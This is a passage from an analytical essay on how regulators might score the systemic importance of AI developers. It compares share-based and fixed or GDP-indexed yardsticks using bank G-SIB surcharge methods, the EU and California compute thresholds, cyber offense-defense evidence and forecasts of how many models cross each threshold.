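If A failed, developers with 60 units would have to expand by two thirds to take on the work of its 40. If F failed, developers with 96 units would have to expand by about 4% to take on the work of its 4. After the tenfold growth, A's failure would leave the work of 400 units to developers with 600, who would still have to expand by two thirds. The burden on the survivors depends only on the failed firm's share, as the argument assumes. It rises faster than the share, since A has ten times F's share but replacing it would take sixteen times as much expansion.

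A failure would damage more than the other developers, though. Suppose AI models do 1% of the economy's work before the growth and 10% after it. A's failure would interrupt 0.4% of the economy's work in the first case and 4% in the second, although A has 40% of the sector both times. A regulator who divides by the sample total is choosing the sector as the relevant system, and one worried about the whole economy would want a different total.

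Share scores also don't show how much harm a failure would do if it hit several developers at once. Developers that rent from the same few data centre owners could all go offline together, and their combined score would be the same whether the economy barely used AI or could hardly run without it.

### Three answers about the same banks

Libertucci and colleagues tested how much the choice of yardstick matters for banks. They used the twelve indicators that banks reported in every year from 2013 to 2022, which leaves out trading volume. For each year they calculated the average score of the banks that were G-SIBs at the time, first with the sample totals and then with other totals.

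One version kept the totals and the exchange rates at their 2013 values, so only changes in the banks' own figures could affect the score. The other versions started from the 2013 totals and raised them each year at the growth rate of something outside the sample, such as world GDP.

| Yardstick | Average G-SIB score, 2013 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Current sample totals (the official method) | Fell by 12 points, or 5% |
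| Totals and exchange rates frozen at 2013 | Fell at first, levelled off in 2015–16, then rose above its starting level |
| 2013 totals, growing with world GDP | Declined |
| 2013 totals, growing with global bank assets | Declined |
| 2013 totals, growing with the assets of banks and other financial firms | Declined |

So the same banks became slightly less important by one measure, more important by another and less important by a third. These results are compatible because each measure compares the banks' growth with something different. Suppose, in round numbers, that the G-SIBs' business grew by 30%, the sample totals by 37% and the world economy by 45%. An average score that started at 100 would end at 130 with frozen totals, 95 with current totals and 90 with totals that grew with GDP.

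Complexity accounted for 8.5 of the 12 points of the official decline. For example, the G-SIBs' share of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives fell from 88% to 82% as other banks expanded. Size barely contributed, because total exposures rose by 35% from 2018 to 2022 both at the G-SIBs and at the other banks in the sample. Neither group gained share from the other, although both had become much larger.

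This is why Libertucci and colleagues warn that the sample is "a self-contained universe". The official scores do not show whether the sample as a whole has outgrown the world economy or the rest of the financial system.

The frozen totals in this comparison are not adjusted for inflation, so part of the rise above the starting level reflects higher prices. All the figures are for the end of the year, when some banks shrink their balance sheets, and the group of G-SIBs changed slightly over the decade. These problems affect the size of the changes more than the general pattern.

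For a regulator worried about damage to the world economy, the comparison with GDP is probably the most relevant, and it points the same way as the official score, so relative measurement has not misled bank regulators much so far. Banks, their sample and the world economy all grew at broadly similar rates, which left little room for the measures to diverge. In AI, the measures would give very different results. If the six developers grew tenfold while the world economy grew by 5%, their scores would be unchanged against the sample total, 9.5 times as high against GDP and ten times as high against a frozen total.

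### Dependence harm

Dependence harm and capability harm need separate treatment. Dependence harm is what users lose when a developer fails or goes offline. Capability harm is the damage a model can do when people misuse it or its developer loses control of it. Dependence harm is close to what bank regulators worry about, and for this kind of harm it is plausible that a larger system can absorb a larger failure.

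Suppose every developer keeps 10% of its computing power idle. If A went offline, the other five developers would have 6 idle units to take over the work of A's 36 busy units, enough for a sixth of it. If F went offline, the others would have 9.6 idle units, more than enough for the work of F's 3.6 busy units. After tenfold growth, all these unit counts would be ten times as large, and the others could still take over a sixth of A's work and all of F's. As long as idle capacity keeps pace with total capacity, a given share score implies the same replaceability at any scale.

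The time available matters too. If A went bankrupt, its data centres would still exist, and another developer could probably rent or buy them within months. In an outage, users would have only hours to switch, so they would already need accounts with another developer and software that works with its models. Growth in the sector doesn't guarantee this, although a larger sector might support more services that switch customers between developers automatically.

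When a developer fails, users can also do the work themselves, but they may become less able to as AI use grows. A company that uses AI for a tenth of its customer service can put staff on the phones during an outage, but one that uses it for nearly all of its customer service may no longer employ enough people who know how to do the work. If many companies come to rely on AI this heavily, each developer's failure will do more harm even if every developer's share of the sample stays the same.

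If the regulator counted the customers who depend on each developer instead of measuring its computing power, it would solve only part of the problem. Developers' shares of those customers would show which developer is hardest to replace, but the regulator would also need the number of customers to know how much of the economy relies on the sector.

### Capability harm

After the tenfold growth, F's share score is still 400, but F now has 40 units, as many as A had at the start. If 40 units were enough to train a model whose capabilities made the regulator want to supervise it closely, F can now train one too. Better training methods might let F do it with even fewer units.

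The share score would still be right if society's defences had improved as much as the models, because F's new model would then be no more dangerous than its old one had been. There is no general reason to expect this, since defences include repaired software, vaccines, laboratory checks and trained staff, which don't automatically increase tenfold when computing power does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a theoretical paper, gives an example from biology: even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody developed with a somewhat weaker one. In such a field, a defender with the better model could still be unable to counter an attack.

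One reply is that defenders use AI too. If the models that help attackers also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, protection could grow as fast as the danger, or faster. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws.

### How equal growth affects attack and defence

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In the model, for attacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

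A simplified example shows why. A program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently. With one unit of effort, each side has a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw. Attackers find about 10 flaws, defenders have found and fixed one of those, and 9 remain usable. If both sides search ten times as hard, each side's chance of missing a particular flaw is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Each side then finds about 65 flaws, and the attackers can use the 35% of theirs that the defenders missed, which is 23. With another tenfold increase, both sides find practically everything and the attackers have nothing left.

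| Effort on each side | Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 65 | 23 | 44 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If effort rises with computing power, the first tenfold increase in computing power more than doubles the danger and the second removes it, while the share scores stay the same. The last column shows how much the result depends on repairs. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides never makes the program safe. Real software also keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws, so defenders may never find them all.

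*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of the same contest, makes the condition precise by dividing the insecurity that one more unit of attacking AI adds by the insecurity that one more unit of defensive AI removes. When both sides add the same amount, security stays level only if this ratio is 1. In the model, attackers' AI can also make existing defences less effective. This effect is zero before anyone has invested and appears once both sides have, so a ratio that favours defenders today could later favour attackers.

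Contests between AI agents provide some evidence that defenders have an advantage. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment with 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper takes this as a sign that attack and defence are balanced, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

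### What happened when defenders got a better model

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. The companies were to use it on their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 companies in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, over the six months before and the six months after the launch.

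The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per company each month. The increase was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. Software makers took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported. Attackers don't seem to have used the additional flaws, since the number of flaws they exploited in the companies' products did not change relative to 26 large firms outside China.

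These results are encouraging for defenders, but some are less certain than others. When Mosk used the 26 large firms as the comparison for disclosures as well, the increase was only about 40%, and that comparison covers just two months after the launch. Exploited flaws are so rare that the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller rise. More importantly, the attackers didn't have the model. The study therefore measures what happens when defenders pull ahead, while the argument for share scores depends on protection keeping up when everyone's models improve.

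Figures for software in general are closer to that case, since attackers and defenders both have access to ordinary commercial models. The Next Web reports figures for the first half of 2026 from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. The number of flaws known to be exploited grew by 10% over the previous six months, while the number published grew by 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, concluded that frontier models are for now more likely to help defenders than attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

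*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google's security researchers, reports a larger increase in attacks. The researchers counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two thirds higher, as Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record. VulnCheck's count also includes many older flaws that attackers had only recently begun to use, which may explain part of the difference.

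According to Greig, the Google researchers attribute the rise to attackers who quickly turn published flaws into working attacks, and think AI may be helping them. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication. Five more groups followed within a week. A defender's discovery can therefore help attackers too, at least until users have installed the fix.

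### Repairs take longer than discoveries

Several analyses from 2026 conclude that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats known flaws as a queue, which stays manageable only while an organisation can repair flaws as fast as they arrive. An organisation that learns of 80 flaws a month and can repair 100 keeps up. If AI raises discoveries tenfold to 800 but only doubles repairs to 200, the backlog grows by 600 a month. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that each open flaw attracts more attackers as others exploit it, so a few flaws with very long delays can account for a very large number of attacks.

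Anthropic's own figures suggest that such a backlog exists. Mosk notes that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the companies in the study disclosed only about 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have. Companies can expand their repair capacity, but they have to pay for it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, so the bank's defences grew with the number of people it could hire.

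Many organisations will not make that effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's assume defenders respond to rising danger, while a large share of companies spend little on security until somebody attacks them. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. These companies have mostly escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, small and badly protected companies will become worth attacking, and their defences will not have improved.

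Software protection may therefore keep pace at companies such as Google or Apple but fall behind at a hospital or a small manufacturer. The reply is weaker outside software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine or drug needs trials and factories, and faster computers shorten those stages much less than the search for a candidate. Loss of control poses a different problem, because defenders would be relying on AI systems trained by similar methods, which might fail in similar ways.

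For capability harm, F's unchanged score of 400 would be right only if defences had kept pace with its models in every field where they could do serious damage. A regulator could investigate this field by field, but would learn nothing about it from the six developers' shares of computing power.

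## Fixed and indexed yardsticks in place of sample totals

If a regulator wants its scores to rise when the whole sector grows, it has to divide by something that doesn't grow with the sector. For about ten years, American bank regulators have given each of their largest banks two scores, one that divides by current sample totals and one that mostly divides by totals frozen more than a decade ago.

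### Two scores for the same bank

Method 1 follows the Basel method. An American bank becomes a G-SIB if its Method 1 score reaches 130. Only G-SIBs calculate a Method 2 score, which helps determine how much extra capital they need. Eight American banks are now G-SIBs.

Method 2 keeps four of the five Basel categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity. For these it uses the average of the sample totals for the ends of 2012 and 2013. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note for a trade group of the largest American banks, set out how regulators turned each frozen total into a fixed coefficient:

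coefficient = 2 × 10,000 × indicator's weight ÷ (average total for 2012 and 2013 × 1.335)

The figure 1.335 converts euros into dollars at the average exchange rate for 2011 to 2013. The bank multiplies its own dollar amount by the coefficient. The 2 at the front doubles the result, so Method 2 scores are generally much higher than Method 1 scores.

Suppose a bank has total exposures of $3,000 billion. The sample total at the end of 2013 was €66,313 billion, or about $88,500 billion, which is close enough to the two-year average for an example. Size has a weight of 20%, so it adds 2 × 10,000 × 0.2 × 3,000 ÷ 88,500, or 136 points, to the bank's Method 2 score. If the bank's exposures grow by 10%, size adds 149 points, whatever other banks do.

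Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, which is money a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from financial firms and other large lenders. In a crisis, these lenders may refuse to renew the loans. The bank might then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which would spread losses to others. No global total exists for this kind of funding, so the bank divides a weighted amount of it by its own risk-weighted assets and multiplies by 350. A bank whose weighted short-term funding equals 20% of its risk-weighted assets gets 70 points.

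Each method produces a capital surcharge, the extra capital a G-SIB must hold, and the larger of the two applies. According to the Federal Reserve, Method 2 surcharges are on average about twice as high as those from Method 1, and Method 2 determines the requirement for all eight banks.

### Why the totals were frozen, and what followed

When the Federal Reserve adopted Method 2 in 2015, it wanted each bank's score to depend only on its own figures. A bank could then predict how a change in its business would affect its capital requirement and plan accordingly. The Basel Committee had dropped a similar idea two years earlier.

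Frozen totals would also help a regulator of AI developers, because an error in the estimate of one developer's computing power would no longer change the other developers' scores.

The main drawback of Method 2 is that inflation and economic growth increase banks' dollar amounts, so scores can rise even if the banks pose no greater risk. The Federal Reserve recognised this from the start and promised to review the method periodically, but after ten years it had not updated the coefficients.

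The two scores moved roughly in parallel until the end of 2019. Banks' balance sheets expanded rapidly during the pandemic, and between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' Method 2 scores rose by 18% in aggregate while their Method 1 scores fell by 3%. The eight banks grew a lot, but the rest of the sample grew at about the same rate.

Frozen totals also preserve old exchange rates. In euros, the sample total for exposures rose by 69% from the end of 2013 to the end of 2024. But the coefficients use a rate of 1.335 dollars per euro, and by the end of 2024 a euro was worth about 1.04 dollars. In dollars, the total grew by only about 30%. Campbell and colleagues estimate that if a bank had kept its share of the global total, its Method 2 size score would have risen by 29% and its Method 1 size score would have stayed the same.

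### The proposal of March 2026

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to correct the coefficients once and then index them every year. The correction would divide the coefficients for the four Basel categories by 1.2, lowering them by a sixth. The factor is based on the difference of about 20 percentage points in how much the two scores have grown since 2019.

After that, the coefficients would fall as nominal GDP rises, meaning the size of the American economy including inflation. Each year the regulator would

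1. average GDP over the latest three calendar years,
2. divide this by the three-year average from just before the rule took effect, and
3. lower the coefficients by the resulting ratio.

If GDP grew steadily by 5% a year, a bank that also grew by 5% would keep its score, and one that grew by 3% would lose about 2% of it. The three-year average smooths out unusual years. If average growth over three years were negative, the coefficients would stay the same, because raising them would increase capital requirements during a long recession.

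The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on indexing to consumer prices. This would keep inflation from raising scores but would let real economic growth do so. The score of a bank that grew in line with the economy would rise slowly, because nominal GDP has grown about 2 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices over the past decade.

The table compares the proposal with three alternatives that the Federal Reserve analysed. The reference bank in the last row is a hypothetical bank that is large but not systemically important. Regulators used it in 2015 to decide how high surcharges should be. All the estimates include the proposed changes to the short-term funding measure.

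| Way of updating the coefficients | Change in Method 2 scores | Change in total extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2, then index to GDP | −22% | −10% |
| Adjust for consumer prices since 2015 | −30% | −18% |
| Use the latest sample totals | −17% | −2.4% |
| Adjust for the reference bank's growth | −33% | −22% |

Indexing to consumer prices produces a larger initial cut than the proposal, even though consumer prices rise more slowly than GDP, because that option counts inflation since 2015. Over the long run, the proposal would lower the coefficients faster. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a Risk.net commentary, estimates that indexing to GDP since 2015 would have cut scores by 43.4%, more than any option in the table. It concludes that the proposal is much more deregulatory in the long run than its first-year effect suggests.

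The proposal would also make the steps between surcharges smaller. Above a score of 189, every 20 points would add 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge, whereas now every 100 points add 0.5. A small change in a coefficient would then be less likely to cause a large jump in a bank's requirement.

### The dispute over how much growth to remove

The banks want a much larger correction. Campbell and colleagues argue that the coefficients should reflect all economic growth since the end of 2012, which they put at 91%. Dividing by 1.91 would lower the coefficients by 48%. They calculate that this would cut the average surcharge for the eight banks from 2.7% to 1.7%, compared with 2.3% under the proposal and 1.4% under Method 1 alone.

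The argument is strongest if the surcharge is meant to reflect the damage a bank could do to the American economy, because that economy has grown by 91%. But Campbell and colleagues also appeal to the Basel method, which compares banks with one another and supports a much smaller correction. For a bank with a constant share of global exposures, dividing the size coefficient by about 1.29 would keep its size score at the 2012–13 level. Dividing by 1.91 to match the economy's growth would lower the score by about a third. The Federal Reserve finds that the sample totals have grown by less than 20% on average across all the indicators.

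Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes any cut and says that capital requirements for these banks should rise because the expected damage from a failure has grown. It wants regulators to reconsider the reference bank in light of the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Neither was a G-SIB, yet the government used an exception for systemic risk when they failed. If the failure of a bank of that size already calls for emergency measures, the reference bank should arguably be smaller, which would raise surcharges for the G-SIBs.

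Better Markets would accept indexing to GDP only with a limit of 2% a year. It cites a law directing regulators to seek capital requirements that rise in expansions and fall in contractions, whereas the index would lower the coefficients fastest during booms. With the limit, the score of a bank that grew by 5% a year along with the economy would rise by about 3% a year. The objection has some force but is easy to overstate, because even without the limit, a bank's score would rise if it outgrew the economy during a boom.

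The factor of 1.2 is also in dispute. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that starting the comparison in 2019 was a "compromise" that won other board members' support. In testimony quoted by Better Markets, she said some of them were uncomfortable with how far requirements would have fallen if the correction had gone back to 2015. Better Markets argues that her account contradicts the published explanation, and that regulators must either disclose the full analysis or propose the cut again.

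The starting year matters less than this exchange suggests if the correction is based on the gap between the two scores. The Federal Reserve notes that this gap is also about 20 percentage points when the comparison starts in 2014. The starting year matters a lot if the correction is based on GDP, so the more important decision was to measure excess growth against Method 1, which is itself a relative score.

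The proposal would multiply the dollar amount of a bank's short-term funding by a coefficient instead of dividing it by the bank's risk-weighted assets. This would lower the score for banks with few risk-weighted assets and raise it for banks with many. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley back the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns.

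The proposal would also reduce the measure's share of total Method 2 scores from about 30% to the 20% regulators originally intended. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* cites an objection from Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who suggests the high share could mean banks' reliance on this funding was a bigger problem than regulators first believed. In that case, the high share would not be a reason to reduce the weight.

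There was still no final rule at the start of December 2026. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Bowman expected a vote on the broader bank capital rules by the end of the year. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that she expected the surcharge rules to be completed soon, but gave no date. The gap between American and Basel surcharges has reached a record, according to Walker (2026) in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*.

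### The six developers after tenfold growth

Suppose the six developers all grow tenfold over three years, so that A goes from 40 units to 400, F from 4 to 40, and the total from 100 to 1,000. The table shows their new amounts divided by several yardsticks, each starting at 100 units. It leaves out Method 2's doubling, so every developer's score starts at its share score.

| Yardstick | Value after three years | A's score | F's score |
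|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen total | 100 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Indexed to consumer prices, rising 3% a year | 109 | 36,606 | 3,661 |
| Indexed to GDP, growing 5% a year | 116 | 34,554 | 3,455 |
| Indexed to the sector's own computing power | 1,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

Indexing to GDP lowers A's score by only about 14%, because the economy grows by 16% while the developers grow by 900%. The choice between consumer prices and GDP is worth billions of dollars in capital for banks, but it hardly affects the developers' scores, which depend mainly on whether the yardstick follows the sector.

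If the regulator indexes to the sector's own computing power, the result is the share score again, but averaging the index over three years would raise scores while the sector grows. Suppose the total had been steady at 100 units before the growth began and then rose to 215, 464 and 1,000. The average of the last three years is 560, so A would score about 7,140 and F about 714. Every score would be 79% higher than at the start, although nobody's share had changed. The scores would fall back over the next two years if the growth stopped.

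Freezing the total prevents one developer's growth from lowering another's score. If A grows tenfold and the other developers don't grow, F's share score drops from 400 to 87, below the banks' cut-off of 130. With a frozen total, F stays at 400. The cut-off also becomes a fixed amount of computing power, so 130 points always means 1.3 units, however large the sector gets.

A frozen total would quickly go out of date in AI, though. The 1.2-fold correction that the Federal Reserve proposed after a decade would offset about ten weeks of growth in AI computing capacity at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year. The banks' surcharge schedule would not work either, because at half a percentage point for every 100 points, A's score of 40,000 would imply extra capital equal to 200% of its risk-weighted assets. A regulator would need obligations that stop increasing at some level, such as a duty to have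 models tested before release.

### What an index for AI should follow

A suitable index should track whatever reduces the risk from a given amount of computing power. It should also use regularly published figures that developers have little influence over. GDP meets the last two conditions well for banks. Whether it tracks what makes AI computing power less risky depends on the harm and on what the regulator measures.

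For dependence harm, GDP is a reasonable yardstick if the regulator also measures developers in economic terms. In the earlier example, A's share of the economy's work rose from 0.4% to 4%, or from 40 to 400 points on a scale where the whole economy is 10,000. F's share rose from 4 points to 40. A cut-off of 130 points would include A after this growth but not F. These scores rise because the economy depends more on the developers, whereas computing power divided by GDP could rise just because models have become larger.

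The world's total AI computing capacity would be a weak alternative to the sample total, even though outsiders already estimate it. Five frontier developers use almost half of it, so it is hardly independent of the developers. It also grows so fast that dividing by it would hide most of the growth the regulator wants to see. At its recent rate, it would be nearly 18 times as large after three years, and A's score would fall to about 2,280 even though A had grown tenfold.

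For capability harm, the index might have to move in the opposite direction. Suppose better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year. After three years, 5 units can do what once took 40, so the yardstick should shrink from 100 units to 12.5. F would then score 3,200 even if it had stayed at its original 4 units. Stronger defences would be a reason to raise the yardstick again, but their strength varies too much between fields for a single figure to represent it well. A regulator would probably do better to test what the models can do and adjust the yardstick to the results.

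Any index would need to adjust automatically, because regulators tend to leave fixed figures unchanged for a long time, in Method 2 and elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that some fixed-dollar thresholds in Federal Reserve regulations have not changed in four decades, and that the Federal Reserve is now working on a plan to index them every five years. Over five years, the largest AI training runs would grow more than three-thousandfold at their recent rate.

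### Taking the larger of two scores

A regulator might hope to get the advantages of both kinds of score by calculating both and using the larger, as American regulators do with surcharges. For a single indicator such as computing power, this has a simple result:

larger score = 10,000 × developer's units ÷ the smaller of the two totals

In a growing sector, the frozen total is always the smaller one, so the share score never counts. After tenfold growth, for example, all six developers would have their frozen scores. The share score would matter only if the sector shrank below its starting size. If every developer lost half of its computing power, A's frozen score would fall to 2,000, but the rule would use its share score, which would still be 4,000. Growth of the whole sector would therefore raise every developer's score, while such a contraction would leave scores at their starting level.

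The rule has more effect on banks because their two scores use partly different indicators and the doubling puts them on different scales. Under the March proposal, Method 1 would determine the surcharge for two of the eight banks. A regulator of AI developers could similarly keep both tests relevant by giving each its own cut-off. The table uses a share of at least 10% for one and at least 20 units of computing power for the other.

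| Test | Designated at the start | After all six grow tenfold | After only A grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of the total | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A |
| At least 20 units | A, B | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B |
| Either test | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B |

The combined test detects growth across the whole sector and keeps B on the list when A grows far ahead of the others. It still drops C and D in the last column, where they have less than 10% of the total and fewer than 20 units. That may be acceptable if models become dangerous at 20 units, but then the regulator has to know where that point is.

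The order of the tests also matters. American banks calculate their Method 2 scores only after being identified as G-SIBs under Method 1. If a regulator copied this procedure and the banks' cut-off, F would leave the list when A grew tenfold, and the regulator would not check F's frozen score of 400. To prevent this, the regulator would have to use both tests when deciding whom to designate.

It might be better to keep the results separate. A high share is a reason to require backup arrangements for customers, while a large absolute amount of computing power is a reason to require security measures and tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer could have one set of duties without the other, and the regulator would not have to decide which score was larger.

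### Yardsticks for insurers and technology providers

In 2016 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors revised its method for identifying global systemically important insurers. For a few indicators, including financial guarantees, it replaced the sample total with an absolute reference value, so a single score combined relative and absolute measures.

Using a reference value instead of the sample total helps when few firms in the sample do a certain kind of business. Suppose the insurers in a sample have sold guarantees worth 10 billion dollars, and one of them sold half. Its share score on that indicator is 5,000, even if its 5 billion is trivial for the financial system. With a reference value of 500 billion, it would score 100. An AI regulator could run into the same problem with a specialised use of AI in which only two or three developers have any customers.

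The European Union uses another kind of outside yardstick for technology companies that serve the financial sector. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors designate critical providers partly by the share of financial firms that rely on them for important functions. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The total here consists of customers instead of competitors, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose 500 of 1,000 hospitals rely on A's models, 200 on B's and 50 on F's, and some use more than one developer. The scores are 5,000, 2,000 and 500. If another 300 hospitals start relying on A and keep their existing suppliers, A's score rises to 8,000 and the others stay the same. If hospitals that used no AI before start relying on F, F's score rises without lowering any other developer's.

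For dependence harm, this is probably a better model than either American score. It tracks the spread of AI through the economy, and it needs no index because the number of hospitals or banks changes slowly. But it treats a hospital that could switch developers within an hour the same as one that would need months, so the EU also considers how hard a provider is to replace. It would also miss a developer that has a dangerous model but no customers.

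## Legal thresholds and distance from the largest training run

Lawmakers have so far used fixed thresholds rather than scores. The European Union and three American states apply special rules to AI models whose training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP. A fixed threshold is simple, but the frontier moves away from it. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold set at the frontier will be one order of magnitude below it after 17 months and two after 34. Someone then has to raise the threshold, or the law has to tie it to the frontier.

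### Who may move the fixed lines

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 argument from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, points out that the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than those. The compute threshold is fixed, but if A pulled far ahead, F could argue that its models no longer belonged in the category.

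The European Commission may change the threshold when technology makes this necessary, for example because training methods or chips have become more efficient. It does so by delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on the choices open to lawmakers, lists some of the criteria, which include test results, the size of the training data and the number of users.

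California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York and Illinois have copied it. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run. The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis, *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025*. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, they will be about seven times as large when the first review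 is due as they were when the governor signed the law in September 2025.

California had earlier tried to write a definition that would last longer. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went through two versions with opposite effects, as *Legal Considerations* explains. The first also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. As training methods improved, models trained on less and less compute would have met that test. The final version instead covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost that much and prices then halved, a run would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to count. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

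Agencies can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. But in the United States, agency rules are easier to challenge in court than laws, and *Legal Considerations* notes that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A legislature that wants an agency to change the threshold therefore has good reason to say so explicitly.

### A forecast of how many models cross each line

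Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028, and how many will fall within a certain distance of the largest training run. They call a threshold of the second kind a frontier-connected threshold; a shorter name is distance threshold. A model is within one order of magnitude of the largest run if its training used at least a tenth as much compute.

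Kumar and Manning used 296 models from 2017 to 2023, taken from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database runs some months behind. The database includes a model if it is widely cited, is widely used, cost more than $1 million to train, set a new standard of performance or has clear historical importance.

The forecast has four steps:

1. **Total computing power.** Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast based on chip supply and spending gave 3.4-fold for all AI computing. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which results in growth of about 4.1-fold a year.
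2. **Training.** They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
3. **The largest run.** They let it take between about 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, with a midpoint of about 16%. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 took 15%.
4. **Everything smaller.** In the historical data, models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest run therefore get about 90% of the compute, the next band gets 9%, and so on. The forecast fills each band with models of random sizes until the band's compute runs out.

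The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training all of that year's models took 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 90% of which went to models that each used at least 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns count all models released so far, while the last counts only that year's.

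| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median count of models above the EU's threshold rises by 32 in 2026 and by 48 in 2028, while the number of new models near the frontier stays at about 15 a year. The number is similarly steady at other distances, with 6 to 8 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run and 20 to 24 within one and a half.

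This steadiness follows almost directly from the assumptions. Since models near the frontier get about 90% of the training compute, their number is roughly

models near the frontier ≈ 0.9 ÷ (largest run's share of training compute × average size relative to the largest run)

If the largest run takes 16% of all training compute and the models near it are on average 40% of its size, there are about 14 of them. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so the result changes with how concentrated compute is, not with how much it grows. If the largest run took half of all training compute, there would be only 4 or 5 models near the frontier, and if it took 5% there would be 45. A regulator could therefore count on a steady workload only if developers kept dividing compute between large and small models as they did before 2024.

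### How well the forecast has held up

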